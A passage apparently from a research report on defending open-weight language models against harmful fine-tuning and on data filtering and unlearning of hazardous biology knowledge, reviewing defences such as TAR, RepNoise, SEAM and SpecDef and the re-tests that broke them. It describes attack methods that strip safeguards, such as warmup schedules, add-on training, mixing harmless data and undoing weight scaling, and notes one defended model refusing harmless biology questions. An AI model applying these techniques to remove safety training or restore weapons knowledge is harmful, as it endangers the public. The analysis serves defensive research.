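The same researchers also tested TAR, which did worse than ordinary refusal training on all three. Training took 2.25 hours of computing time with PATCHER, 1 hour with ordinary refusal training and 2.5 hours with TAR. A version of PATCHER that runs attack and defence in parallel took 1.55 hours. The defended model learned the mathematics about as well as the others, with no sign of the heavy loss of ability that TAR causes. However, this was a narrow check, and the model had few other abilities to lose.

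PATCHER therefore makes it practical to train against long simulated attacks, seemingly without much damage to the model, but it is much less clear whether it can stop a determined attacker. When the harmful examples came from another collection, Toxic-DPO, attacks still succeeded on 71.4 per cent of the AdvBench requests, hardly better than the 76.1 per cent for ordinary refusal training. The protection also weakened as the attacker's data set grew. Lengthening the simulated attack from 50 to 300 steps helped a great deal, but additional steps beyond that helped less. The researchers suspect that a longer simulation drifts away from what a real attacker with different data would do. If they are right, more computing power alone will not be enough to stop such an attacker.

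### Planning for any small change

Some defenders skip the simulated attack and try to make the safeguards stable under every change up to a certain size. This is the robust-basin template:

**L_def(θ) = max_{δ∈Δ} L_align(θ + δ) + λL_c(θ)**

Here δ is a change to the model and Δ is the set of changes the defender considers. The "max" selects the change in Δ that does the most damage, and training minimizes that damage. The name comes from picturing the loss as a landscape, where a model at the bottom of a wide, flat basin can move farther in any direction before its loss rises than a model in a narrow hole can.

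In the one-weight example, Δ might contain every shift of up to 2 in either direction. A shift of −2 is the worst for safety, so the defender again ends up with a weight near 5 if that doesn't reduce capability.

The methods differ mostly in what they disturb. Vaccine disturbs the model's internal activity while training it to refuse, and T-Vaccine does the same only in selected layers. VAA disturbs the weights and emphasizes the training examples on which the model currently does worst. LoX pushes the weights further along the main directions in which safety training changed them, and needs no additional training.

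These methods don't need to simulate a long attack, but they assume a bound on Δ that a real attacker doesn't have to stay within. Each training step moves the weights a little, and enough steps can take them out of the basin, however wide the defender has made it. The template fits best where someone can limit how far the weights move, such as a company that sells fine-tuning on its own servers.

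### Removing what the attacker would reuse

Information-removal defences try to destroy the knowledge that refusal training leaves in place:

**L_def(θ) = L_align(θ) − βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ; D_h)**

Because L_h has a minus sign, training raises the harmful loss, making the model worse at producing harmful answers. R_purge is high when the model's internal activity on the harmful examples D_h still contains useful structure. α and β weight the terms.

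RepNoise, introduced in *Representation Noising*, trains the model to do well on harmless text, to do badly at predicting harmful answers, and to turn its internal activity on harmful text into random noise. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as a shift from keeping outputs safe on the surface to eliminating the information that harmful tasks would use.

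The noise term is there because a model can be bad at producing harmful answers while its earlier layers still represent harmful text in full detail. An attacker then has to repair only the last part of the process. Write X for the harmful text a model reads, Z for its internal activity and Y for its output. Information about X can reach Y only through Z, so

**I(X; Y) ≤ I(X; Z)**

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. If Z looks like the same random noise whatever the text says, I(X; Z) is zero and the output can reveal nothing about the text either. RepNoise pushes towards this state in every layer by comparing a sample of the model's activity with a sample of noise and penalising the difference.

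RepNoise was tested on Llama-2-7B-chat against attacks that used 1,000 or 10,000 harmful examples at three step sizes. A classifier scored the answers for harmfulness. Under the attack with 10,000 examples and the largest step size, the undefended model's score rose from 0.05 to 0.73, while the model with RepNoise reached only 0.12. Without the noise term, the score reached 0.77, so the protection depended on that term. Extra refusal training didn't help. Under the weakest attack, the model that had received it scored 0.75, compared with 0.47 for the undefended model.

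They report no loss of general capability and say the model can still learn harmless tasks. They claim protection against attacks that use data similar to the defence's, including kinds of harm from the same collection that the defence did not use.

Missing information about harm cannot be the whole reason that RepNoise resisted the 10,000-example attack. A control experiment applied the same attack to a network with random weights, which contained no information about harm or anything else, and it scored between 0.82 and 0.86. Part of this is an artefact, since a network can get a high score merely by imitating the harmful examples. But the random network did learn to imitate them, which the RepNoise model did not. RepNoise probably also leaves the weights at a point from which ordinary training makes slow progress, and a different kind of training might overcome this.

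### Making harmful training destructive

Coupling traps accept that the attacker will make progress and try to attach a cost to it:

**L_def(θ) = L_align(θ) + L_couple(θ; D_h, D_c)**

D_c is a set of harmless tasks. L_couple is low when getting better at the harmful examples in D_h makes the model worse at the harmless tasks in D_c. Unlike CTRAP, these methods do not need to simulate an attack.

SEAM, from *Self-Destructive Language Model* (2025), creates the link through gradients. Let g_h be the gradient of the harmful loss and g_c the gradient of the capability loss. An attacker takes a step of size η against g_h. For a small step, the capability loss becomes

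**L_c(θ − ηg_h) ≈ L_c(θ) − η(g_h · g_c)**

The product g_h · g_c is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. SEAM trains the model until the gradients oppose each other, which makes the product negative. The last term then adds to the capability loss, so each step towards harmful answers reduces the model's general ability. SEAM also trains refusals and raises the harmful loss before release, so the attacker has to train the model further and damages it more in the process.

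The SEAM paper, which used Alpaca, a public set of general instructions, as its harmless data, reports that the model remains useful until someone attacks it. It also reports that, across a range of harmful fine-tuning attacks, the attacker had to choose between a weak attack and a badly damaged model. This result is attractive to developers because the defence would barely affect ordinary users.

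SDD sets a similar trap using only training examples. It teaches the model to respond to harmful requests with fluent answers about something unrelated. An attacker who trains the model to answer those requests properly has to undo that habit, and undoing it is meant to damage the model's general ability to follow instructions.

A coupling trap is weak against an attacker who mixes ordinary tasks in with the harmful examples. Suppose a model has two weights, with a harmful-loss gradient g_h = (2, 1) and a capability-loss gradient g_c = (−2, 1). (These numbers are invented too.) The product g_h · g_c is −3, so with a step size of 0.1, a purely harmful step lowers the harmful loss by 0.5 and raises the capability loss by 0.3. If the attacker instead trains on both kinds of data and follows the sum of the two gradients, (0, 2), both losses fall by 0.2. The harmful loss falls more slowly, but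 the attack no longer damages the model's capability.

The same holds for any number of weights. Unless the two gradients point in exactly opposite directions, some small step lowers both losses. SEAM can make such steps inefficient, especially if the gradients are nearly opposite, but the attacker can collect harmless data as easily as the defender did. SEAM's developers tested several attacks adapted to the defence. They left for future work the problem of attacks that pursue a specific harmful task while preserving the model's capabilities.

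## Do these defences hold when others test them?

These defences rarely hold for long when others test them. Papers that introduce a defence often report that it withstands thousands or tens of thousands of steps of harmful fine-tuning. However, the best defences last several hundred steps when outsiders attack the models, according to a review by Casper and colleagues that Hossain and colleagues cite.

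### Running the same attack again

Qi and colleagues re-tested TAR and RepNoise using the defended models that the inventors had published. For RepNoise, they repeated the inventors' experiment with the same program, data, settings and harmfulness classifier, except that they shuffled the harmful examples. The original program had shown the model these examples in a fixed order, so every run gave the same result. Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, and at two of the three step sizes, the most successful run left the RepNoise model almost as harmful as an undefended Llama-2-7B-Chat after the same attack.

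TAR did no better. For three attacks, the original paper reported biology exam scores that were near chance in two cases and about 45 per cent in the third. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times with different random seeds, the best run of each passed 60 per cent, not far below the model's score before the defence was added. Because these attacks ran for 1,000 steps, the results refute TAR's original claim of resistance for up to 5,000 steps more clearly than its corrected claim of consistent resistance up to only 500.

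TAR's inventors had also reported an average over 28 attacks. In the biology tests, 20 of those attacks used the same data with different settings. An average is a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve, because an attacker can try several times and keep the best result.

Qi and colleagues then worked out why TAR had resisted some attacks. In the first few steps of fine-tuning, the gradients became enormous, the weights changed abruptly, and the model broke. Warmup, a common precaution in which training starts with tiny steps and gradually enlarges them, could prevent this. One of the original attacks had used 30 warmup steps and sometimes failed. When Qi and colleagues used 100, and reduced the step size again towards the end, the attack succeeded consistently. Because warmup is routine, an attacker could beat the defence this way without knowing it was there. TAR also largely failed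 against attackers who train a small add-on and leave the original weights alone, which the TAR paper had reported without drawing attention to it.

The attacks became more reliable when they were run with a widely used Hugging Face training program instead of the inventors' own. The RepNoise model then ended up as vulnerable as the undefended one.

Both methods try to remove harmful information, but the re-tests suggest that much of it remained. Fine-tuning the RepNoise model on just 100 harmless examples largely restored its ability to answer harmful questions and its tendency to do so. Fine-tuning the TAR model on text that its inventors had chosen as safe to keep largely restored its score on the biology exam. Data that contain nothing about weapons can't teach a model about weapons, so the knowledge must have survived in some form. Without any fine-tuning, an earlier published version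 of the TAR model scored about 25 per cent in the exam's standard format, but more than 45 per cent when Qi and colleagues put the questions in the model's usual chat format and read the answers out of its free text. The later version fixed this, but the fix also made the model balk at harmless biology questions.

Qi and colleagues tested only two methods, each on one small model. They present their results mainly as a warning that such defences are hard to evaluate, and they acknowledge that better versions may follow.

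### Training for longer

A developer might respond by fixing each weakness that Qi and colleagues found. Zloczower and colleagues asked whether a correctly built defence would then survive an attacker who changes only the length of the attack.

Zloczower and colleagues applied six defences (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four open-weight chat models with 7 to 8 billion weights each. They attacked every defended model at three step sizes, for 72 runs in total, and attacked the undefended originals in the same way. Each attack trained an add-on on 9,000 harmful requests with compliant answers, going through the set three times in 3,375 steps. At 21 points during training, they measured the model's capability and used a grading model to score its answers to 1,000 new harmful requests from 0 (useless to the person asking) to 1.

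The defended model was more harmful at the end of all 72 runs than at release, by an average of 0.372. In most runs, harmfulness rose during the first epoch, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model. On Llama-3.1-8B at the largest step size, the six defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 after three epochs and the undefended model scored 0.528, so the defences had made practically no difference.

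"All 72" overstates how uniform the failure was, since it includes any rise, and the smallest was only 0.022. The exception was VAA on Zephyr-7B, a chat model built on Mistral's, where harmfulness stayed at or below 0.069 at every step size. However, the defended Zephyr started with a capability score of 0.425, against 0.664 for the ordinary one, so the developer would have had to give up over a third of the model's measured ability before anyone attacked it. At the largest step size, the defended model's score finished at 0.378.

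Self-destruction also occurred, but the effect was weak. When CTRAP defended Zephyr, harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521 at the largest step size, while capability fell from 0.574 to 0.501, a real loss but one an attacker could tolerate. The attack also used only harmful examples, with no ordinary tasks mixed in to protect the model's abilities, so the test was easier for CTRAP and SDD than a practical attack would be.

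The experiment has other limits. Zloczower and colleagues ran each attack once, with a single random seed, on one data set. They tested six of the fifteen methods they had catalogued, and none that relies mainly on removing information. They measured capability with 600 questions, which they had also used to choose settings for four of the defences. They attacked VAA on Zephyr for only three epochs, so nobody knows whether it would hold for ten. None of these limits overturns the Llama-3.1 result, where all six defences performed the same as no defence.

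### Why a flat loss buys only delay

Some anchoring defences try to leave the released model on a nearly flat stretch of the harmful loss, where each training step achieves very little. Picture one weight that has to travel a distance w across this stretch before the loss starts to fall steeply. If the slope is s and the attacker's step size is η, each step moves the weight by η × s, so the number of steps needed to cross is

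**N = w / (η × s)**

With invented values of w = 2 and η = 0.1, crossing takes 20 steps without a defence, when the slope is 1. It takes 2,000 steps if the defence flattens the slope to 0.01, and 20,000 if the slope falls to 0.001. These are large gains, but the number of steps, N, remains finite for any finite width w and any slope above zero, and the attacker decides how long to train.

The attacker also chooses η. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, note that a flat loss allows larger steps without making training unstable. In the example, raising η from 0.1 to 1 cuts 2,000 steps to 200. Most of these tests also used AdamW, a training method that divides each step by the recent size of the gradient and so cancels much of the effect of a gentle slope. A slope of exactly zero would stop an attacker who trains only on harmful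 examples, but other data could still push the weights off the flat part, much as training on harmless data undid the RepNoise and TAR defences.

Real models don't necessarily look like this. Zloczower and colleagues call the flat stretch one possible mechanism, and say that the version of TAR that protects refusals need not flatten the harmful loss. But they raise the same kind of objection to the other defences, which is that each protects the model only up to some limit, and an attacker can train past it.

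### Searching for the best attack

Published results for different defences are hard to compare because each team picks its own attacks and measures. Hossain and colleagues built TamperBench to test every model against the same attacks. They ran nine attacks on 21 open-weight models with up to 8 billion weights, including five defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had published. For each model and attack, they tried 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result in which the model lost no more than a tenth of its score on a general knowledge test. This is closer to what a competent attacker would do than using fixed settings.

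Each of the 21 models scored above 0.74 for harmfulness after at least one attack, on the same 0-to-1 scale that Zloczower and colleagues used. A form of jailbreak-tuning was the most effective attack on 14 of the models and averaged 0.84. It fine-tunes the model on harmful requests phrased so that its tendency to follow instructions competes with its safety training. But the choice of attack mattered little, since ordinary harmful fine-tuning of all the weights averaged 0.82 and training a small add-on averaged 0.81. The other fine-tuning attacks that used harmful data scored between 0.76 and 0.79.

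Among the five published defended models, TAR held up best by harmfulness alone. Its worst harmfulness result was 0.12 lower than the undefended model's 0.88. But even before any attack, it scored about 0.18 on the general test, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Part of that drop came from answers in the wrong format, and the rest from wrong answers. A model defended with a method called CRL kept its ability, but its worst harmfulness result was 0.87, almost the same as with no defence.

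Hossain and colleagues then rebuilt seven defences and applied each to three models. Booster, CRL, RSN-Tune and SDD changed average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04 on the two chat models. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct and had no effect on the other two models. CTRL and T-Vaccine badly damaged the Llama models, cutting their general score from between 0.38 and 0.46 to under 0.10, and the models still complied with harmful requests after the attacks, with average harmfulness of 0.70 or more.

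The models in TamperBench are small, but preliminary runs on bigger ones gave no sign that size protects them. After training on 64 harmful examples, Llama-3-70B-Instruct scored 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version. The bigger models had no special defence, so these runs don't show whether defences work better at scale.

A smaller benchmark takes another approach. Dahlgren and Muhamed (2026), in *TamperTest*, attacked eleven models for 500 steps and tested them every 100 steps, because a model that stays safe for 400 steps resists better than one that fails at step 50, even if both end in the same state. At each point t they multiplied two scores:

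**TRS(t) = safety(t) × capability(t)**

Safety is the share of questions that the model gets wrong on the hazardous biology exam, and capability is its average score on three general tests. Each result is the sum of safety multiplied by capability over the whole attack, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Score over the whole attack |
|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini (no added defence) | 0.358 |
| Qwen3 1.7B (no added defence) | 0.334 |
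| Llama 3 8B with LAT | 0.321 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (no added defence) | 0.316 |
| Llama 3 8B with RR | 0.297 |
| Llama 3 8B with TAR | 0.145 |

LAT and RR defend a model by working on its internal activity. TAR came last of all eleven models (the paper's text gives it 0.161, which would still put it last). Its safety score was 0.917, but its capability score was 0.144, lower than guessing would earn on four-option questions, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers.

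TamperTest ranks the TAR model last because its measure also counts whether the model is still useful, which matters to a developer but isn't part of a security test. An attacker who wanted biological knowledge got nothing of value from the model, so the defence held by the definition of tamper resistance given earlier. LAT's narrow lead over the undefended Llama is meaningless, since each exam had only 100 questions and the comparison is with Llama 3.1 rather than Llama 3. Dahlgren and Muhamed also used only one step size for their main comparison. If the TAR model broke because the first steps were too large, as Qi and colleagues found, starting with smaller steps might have recovered the knowledge.

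Tests led by Rosati, who also led the work on RepNoise, show how much the step size matters. The team tried to restore hazardous biology knowledge in models protected by ten earlier defences, using five step sizes. The table shows the average number of steps before the model scored above 60 per cent on the exam.

| Step size (millionths) | No defence | RepNoise | TAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | not within 510 | not within 510 |
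| 5 | 30 | 40 | 126 |
| 8 | 20 | 30 | 76 |
| 10 | 20 | 30 | 66 |
| 30 | 10 | 33 | 66 |

Both defences appear to work when tested only at the smallest step size. At larger step sizes, TAR still slows the attacker by a factor of three to seven, but on a small model that is a few dozen extra training steps. None of the ten defences held across the whole range tested.

### How far theory rules out a defence

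Rosati and colleagues also tried to find out whether a developer can slow an attacker's training by as much as they like. In the simplest setting they consider, where the loss is shaped like a single bowl, the standard guarantee for the fastest method that uses only gradients requires about

**k = √(2Ld² / ε)**

steps. Here d is the distance from the released weights to the ones the attacker wants, ε is how close to the best possible loss the attacker needs to get, and L is the largest curvature, which measures how sharply the slope can change. A defender could try to increase d, but fine-tuning usually begins close to its goal, and earlier attempts to lengthen the journey failed. The defender could also try to trap the attacker at a bad low point in the loss, but such points are rare, hard to find and possible to escape. That leaves L. With a larger L the attacker has to take smaller steps,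 because a step that is too big overshoots and makes the loss worse.

Their method, SpecDef, raises the curvature without changing what the model does. If a model multiplied its input by a single weight, 3, SpecDef would replace that weight with 30,000 and add a second weight of 0.0001 after it, so the output would still be three times the input. Adding just 0.0001 to the second weight would then double the output, whereas adding it to the original weight would have had almost no effect. Real models have large tables of weights, and SpecDef makes the corresponding change to selected directions in a few of these tables. Applying it to ten layers of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b takes under 15 seconds.

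The defence worked far better than earlier methods against ordinary attacks. With a multiplier of 10,000, every attempt to restore a Llama model's biology knowledge wrecked the model at all five step sizes. Reliably stopping attacks on the model's refusals required a multiplier of a million. Scores on ordinary tests changed by about a point at most, so the developer loses little performance by using the defence.

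An attacker who understands the trick can undo it. In the toy example, replacing the two weights, 30,000 and 0.0001, with their product, 3, restores the original model. Rosati and colleagues concede this and prove that a better-hidden version wouldn't be secure either. If M is the largest stretching factor (singular value) in any of a model's n layers, an attacker can lower it to M^(1/k) by adding at most (k − 1) × n simple layers. When M is 10,000, choosing k = 4 reduces it to 10. If the defender squares M to 100 million, the attacker needs k = 8 to get it back down to 10. The defender's multiplier therefore has to grow exponentially to keep up with linear growth in the attacker's model. In their experiments, the hazardous knowledge came back within a few steps once the attacker had added enough layers, although the researchers lacked the computing power to try this on more than one layer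 of the 8-billion-weight Llama.

This limit applies to the broad class of defences that protect a model by controlling how fast harmful training converges, and it assumes an attacker skilled enough to recognise what the defender did. Other kinds of defence might still work, and Rosati and colleagues conclude that researchers should look for methods that don't amount to slowing convergence. Self-destruction seems to fall outside the theorem because it aims to spoil the model the attacker ends up with, however quickly the attack proceeds, but so far it has failed in experiments.

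None of this theory covers tampering without training. *Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* reports that safeguards designed to resist fine-tuning were still easy to break with altered instructions or edits to the model's internal activity.

### Does raising the cost deter anyone?

Supporters of tamper resistance can answer that a defence experts can break is still useful if it stops the many would-be attackers who have little money or skill. Tamirisa and colleagues took their results as evidence that progress on tamper resistance is tractable, and Qi and colleagues grant that such defences may make attacks harder in some cases without improving security in the worst case.

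The best evidence for this reply comes from a deliberately weak attack that Hossain and colleagues ran, with at most 64 training steps and only 2 per cent harmful examples in the data. After they tuned Booster's settings against this attack, it reduced harmfulness on Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07. Another team's version of TAR reduced it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Under the full-strength attack, both defences left harmfulness at 0.82 or higher on every model. So these methods can help a law firm whose training data happen to contain a few harmful examples, and they may hinder a careless beginner.

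Deterring deliberate misuse is much harder, because only one person has to break the defence and share the result. As an invented example, suppose that 1,000 people try to break a defended model, and each independently has a 1 per cent chance of succeeding and posting it online. The chance that at least one of them does so is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, which is over 99.9 per cent. Everyone else can then download the broken model, which takes almost no skill or money. The defence therefore has to withstand the richest or most skilled person who is willing to share.

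The measured costs are too low to change this. At the step sizes that worked best for the attacker, TAR multiplied the number of training steps the attacker needed by about seven. If costs rose in proportion, the $4,400 that Anthropic spent on its altered version of GLM-5.3 would become about $30,000, which a criminal gang or a startup that sells such models could afford. Even a hundredfold increase, to $440,000, would not stop a company with paying customers.

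The cost argument is stronger where attackers have reasons not to share. A state or a criminal group might keep its altered model secret, so each new attacker would have to break the defence itself. A defence that blocks only knowledge about biological weapons would also give hobbyists who want an uncensored chatbot little reason to attack it, and these hobbyists produce many of the altered models now in circulation. A delay of some months could also be useful if defenders used the time well, but nobody has yet shown a delay that long. And someone planning mass murder needs only one other person to have broken the model and posted it.

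### Have developers adopted any of this?

By late 2025 no major developer had released weights with such a defence, judging by an indicator that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, compiled for eight leading AI companies. Anthropic had released no weights, and the indicator lists "No tamper-resistant safeguards" for the other seven. Meta, DeepSeek and Z.ai had released the weights of frontier models (Llama 4 Maverick, R1 and GLM-4.6), while OpenAI, Google, xAI and Alibaba had released the weights of less capable ones.

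The indicator does not record reasons, but the test results suggest some plausible ones. The defence with the largest measurable effect on TamperBench cut the model's general score by more than half, and the defended models in all these experiments had at most 20 billion weights, far fewer than the 235 billion in Alibaba's Qwen3. A developer may have tried a defence since then. If Z.ai did so with GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it achieved little, since a version without refusals went on sale soon afterwards.

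## Can dangerous knowledge be kept out of the weights instead?

Every defence in those tests starts from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. A developer can instead try to remove that knowledge, which is called unlearning, or keep the material out of the training data, which is called data filtering. Data filtering has resisted fine-tuning better than unlearning has. But it helps only when the danger comes from specialised knowledge, and the published tests used models far smaller than frontier models.

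### Unlearning

A language model doesn't keep each fact in its own place, where someone could find and delete it. Unlearning methods therefore train the finished model further, using a "forget set" of hazardous text and a "retain set" of text on subjects it should still know. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced a widely used method called RMU, which changes the model's internal activity. Write h(x) for the activity in one layer when the model reads a text x, and h₀(x) for the activity in the same layer before unlearning. RMU makes this sum small:

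**L(θ) = ‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²**

Here x_f is a text from the forget set, x_r is a text from the retain set, u is a random direction and c is a fixed number. The first term pushes the activity on all hazardous text towards the same meaningless pattern. The second keeps the activity on other text as it was, and α sets the balance between them.

The same paper introduced the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy exam (WMDP), which Tamirisa and colleagues used to test TAR. According to *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026), about 1,270 WMDP questions are on biology, 1,990 on computer security and 408 on chemistry. Ideal unlearning would bring the WMDP score down to chance and leave the MMLU score unchanged.

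WMDP is an imperfect measure. The knowledge it tests is harmless in itself, so a high score doesn't mean a model could help someone build a weapon. A model can also score well without the knowledge. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer gets 46 per cent of the biology questions right. They made two stricter versions of the test. One drops the questions that three other models could answer from the options alone. The other, called cloze, measures the probability the model assigns to each answer without showing it the options side by side.

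Unlearned knowledge comes back quickly because most of it is still in the weights. RMU only scrambles the model's internal activity on hazardous text, so an attacker just has to undo the scrambling. O'Brien and colleagues showed this with circuit breaking, a related method that also disrupts this activity. Fine-tuning the protected model on ordinary Wikipedia articles soon removed the protection, much as harmless data had undone RepNoise and TAR.

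*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) directly compared RMU with filtering. Before fine-tuning, the RMU model was much worse than the filtered models at predicting text on the forbidden subject. Under fine-tuning, its error dropped steeply almost at once, while the filtered models improved gradually. RMU would therefore have looked safer in a test at release, even though it was less safe against an attacker who could fine-tune the model.

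### The Deep Ignorance experiment

The main test of whether data filtering withstands attack is *Deep Ignorance*, a paper by researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. They trained several models from scratch that differed only in how their data was filtered, then tried to teach the models trained on filtered data the missing knowledge.

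Their filter has two stages. In the first, a program searched every training document for technical terms that a language model had extracted from scientific papers that WMDP's makers had labelled as hazardous. About 92 per cent of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms, and the researchers kept those without further checks, which saved computation. In the second stage, a small classifier trained on nearly 200,000 labelled documents estimated whether each remaining document was really about the hazardous subjects or only shared some vocabulary with them. A stricter version of the filter skips the classifier and removes every document with two or more of the terms.

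Each model had 6.9 billion weights and trained on 550 billion tokens, the last 50 billion in a final phase with more instructional and specialist text. The filtered models trained twice on some of the remaining documents to reach the same total. Filtering added 0.61 to 0.83 per cent to the computing needed for training, depending on how much of the data the classifier processed.

The table gives the scores in per cent before any attack. The general average covers MMLU and three tests of common sense and reading.

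| Filter in main phase | Filter in final phase | Biothreat, multiple choice | Biothreat, cloze | MMLU | General average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 | 56.1 |
| Terms only | Terms only | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 | 55.5 |
| Terms only | Terms and classifier | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 | 57.9 |
| Terms and classifier | Terms and classifier | 35.3 | 25.7 | 43.9 | 57.4 |
| Terms and classifier | Terms only | 36.8 | 25.2 | 43.2 | 56.2 |

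On the cloze version, filtering reduced the score to about chance. On the multiple-choice version, it removed at most half of the unfiltered model's margin over guessing, either because some knowledge got through the filter or because the models had learned tricks for multiple-choice tests. General ability hardly changed, a much better result than TAR's loss of more than ten points on unrelated knowledge. But the unfiltered model had little knowledge to begin with. O'Brien and colleagues stopped adding training once the model answered half of the standard WMDP biology questions correctly, and they say it can't compete with other open models of its size.

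O'Brien and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on the hazardous papers, going through 24,453 documents twice. The filtered models resisted this fine-tuning for up to 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, which the researchers put at more than ten times what defences added after training could withstand. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not raise the models' biothreat scores, so a company that adapts such a model to its own work would not restore the knowledge by accident.

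The researchers had more success with another attack, which interfered with the models' internal activity to draw out correct answers. It was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice questions but failed on the cloze version, so they suspect that it drew out test-taking tricks rather than knowledge of biology.

The 10,000-step attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, which would cost roughly $70 at $2 per GPU-hour, the rate for Anthropic's alteration of GLM-5.3. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can almost certainly run thousands more. They expect the main obstacle to be getting good training text, since Li and colleagues spent over $200,000 making the WMDP data sets and exams, and text with real weapons knowledge may be much harder to put together.

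That seems right for an attacker who doesn't know the field and can't tell which papers matter, but it is less reassuring about one who does. Documents filtered out of the training data are still on the web, and the papers used in this attack came from PubMed, a public index of medical research.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching the models false biology. They had another model rewrite the hazardous papers with errors and mixed these versions into the final training phase. This gave no clear improvement over filtering alone, and fine-tuning on the false papers often raised the biothreat scores.

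### What developers have done

Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have all mentioned filtering harmful content from their training data. OpenAI did so for its open-weight gpt-oss models, focusing mainly on hazardous biology. O'Brien and colleagues complain that none of these companies had said precisely what it removed, how much, or how it judged the result, so outsiders can't tell how much safety the filters added.

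In a later experiment published by Anthropic, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and trained models from scratch without it. The models' margin over random guessing on a test of harmful capabilities fell by 33 per cent, with no loss of useful abilities. On a four-option test, a hypothetical score of 55 per cent would fall to 45. That is a worthwhile reduction, but the models kept two thirds of their margin over guessing, so they still knew a good deal about the dangerous subjects.

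### Finer filters and removable modules

The most informative follow-ups of 2026 did not repeat *Deep Ignorance* on a larger model. They used smaller ones and changed the method.

Rathi and Radford filter individual tokens rather than whole documents. If a news report about farming contains one sentence on a virus, a document filter must either keep the sentence or discard the whole report. Their method either stops the model from learning to predict the flagged tokens or replaces them with a blank. They couldn't afford models large enough to have dangerous abilities, so they used models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights and treated medicine as the forbidden subject and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep.

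They express the effect as a slowdown. If a filtered model trained with computing C predicts medical text as well as an unfiltered model trained with computing C₀, the slowdown is C/C₀. For the largest models it was about 30 when they filtered documents and over 7,000 when they blanked out tokens. The slowdown also grew with the size of the model. A simplified calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose the error on medical text falls as C⁻ᵃ without filtering and more slowly, as C⁻ᵇ, with it, where C counts multiples of a small budget at which both errors are equal. The two errors match when C₀ = C^(b/a), so

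**slowdown = C / C₀ = C^(1 − b/a)**

If b is half of a, then 100 times the computing gives a slowdown of 10, and 10,000 times gives a slowdown of 100.

The slowdown is a poor measure of how hard an attack would be, though, because an attacker doesn't repeat the original training. To measure that difficulty, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model. At the largest size, the attacker needed 13 times as much text to overcome token blanking as to overcome RMU, but only 1.5 times as much to overcome document filtering, the method O'Brien and colleagues had used. The two teams chose different subjects, models, unlearning methods and definitions of success, so their results don't contradict each other, but "more than ten times" clearly doesn't hold for document filtering in general. Rathi and Radford also found that larger models needed less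 medical text to catch up, as a proportion of their original training, which is a bad sign for using filtering to protect a frontier model.

Filtering can also weaken the model in neighbouring subjects. The token-filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on other sciences and the humanities, but slightly worse on biology. However, the experiment eased an old worry that a model has to know about a danger to refuse to discuss it, because the model only had to recognise that a subject was unfamiliar. After refusal training on medical questions, the model with blanked-out tokens refused new ones twice as often as the unfiltered model, with no noticeable increase in refusals of ordinary requests.

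To filter training data, a developer must decide what to leave out before the most expensive part of training begins. A lab that wants to sell a model with full knowledge of virology and release one without it would have to train twice. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GRAM to avoid this. According to Anthropic, GRAM adds extra neurons to every layer of the network and divides them into modules, one for each category of risky knowledge. Ordinary text trains the model in the usual way, but text about virology updates only the virology module. The developer can later switch that module off for some users or delete it before releasing the weights.

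In models of 50 million to 5 billion weights, Roland and colleagues found that switching off one model's modules in turn made it behave much like several models trained on separately filtered data. AE Studio (2026), which led the work with Anthropic, says the deleted knowledge stayed out even when simulated attackers tried to train it back in. That claim comes from a press release, and the company has an interest in the method's success. Anthropic calls the results preliminary, has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will. If GRAM works, it would give labs deciding whether to keep weights closed an option between releasing everything and releasing nothing. Amodei called it potentially promising in his July post.

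### Supplying or inferring what is missing

A model can use information in its prompt that it never learned in training. To measure this, O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of hazardous papers. The filtered models answered well when given the relevant abstract in the prompt. Someone could therefore restore much of what the filter removed by connecting a filtered model to a search engine, without fine-tuning it.

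Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model helped here, because it disrupted the model's handling of hazardous text wherever the text came from. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who fine-tuned the model and then supplied the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues reply that a person who can find the right paper could read it themselves, so the model adds little. This is a fair point when the answers appear in an abstract. It is weaker when the model has to combine fifty papers, explain them to a beginner and work out why an experiment failed. A filtered model that reasons well could do much of that by reading the documents when asked, and the *Deep Ignorance* models were too weak to show whether it would.

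A capable model might also work out the missing knowledge from what remains. GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, is a modest precedent. Rathi and Radford recall that it picked up basic French from the few French words in some of its English training documents. A filter has to catch nearly all such fragments, and some texts may build a dangerous ability without mentioning the subject. In *Does GRAM remain useful when models become capable of learning continually*, a question on the forum LessWrong, a reader raises a similar worry about future models that could re-derive whatever their developers left out.

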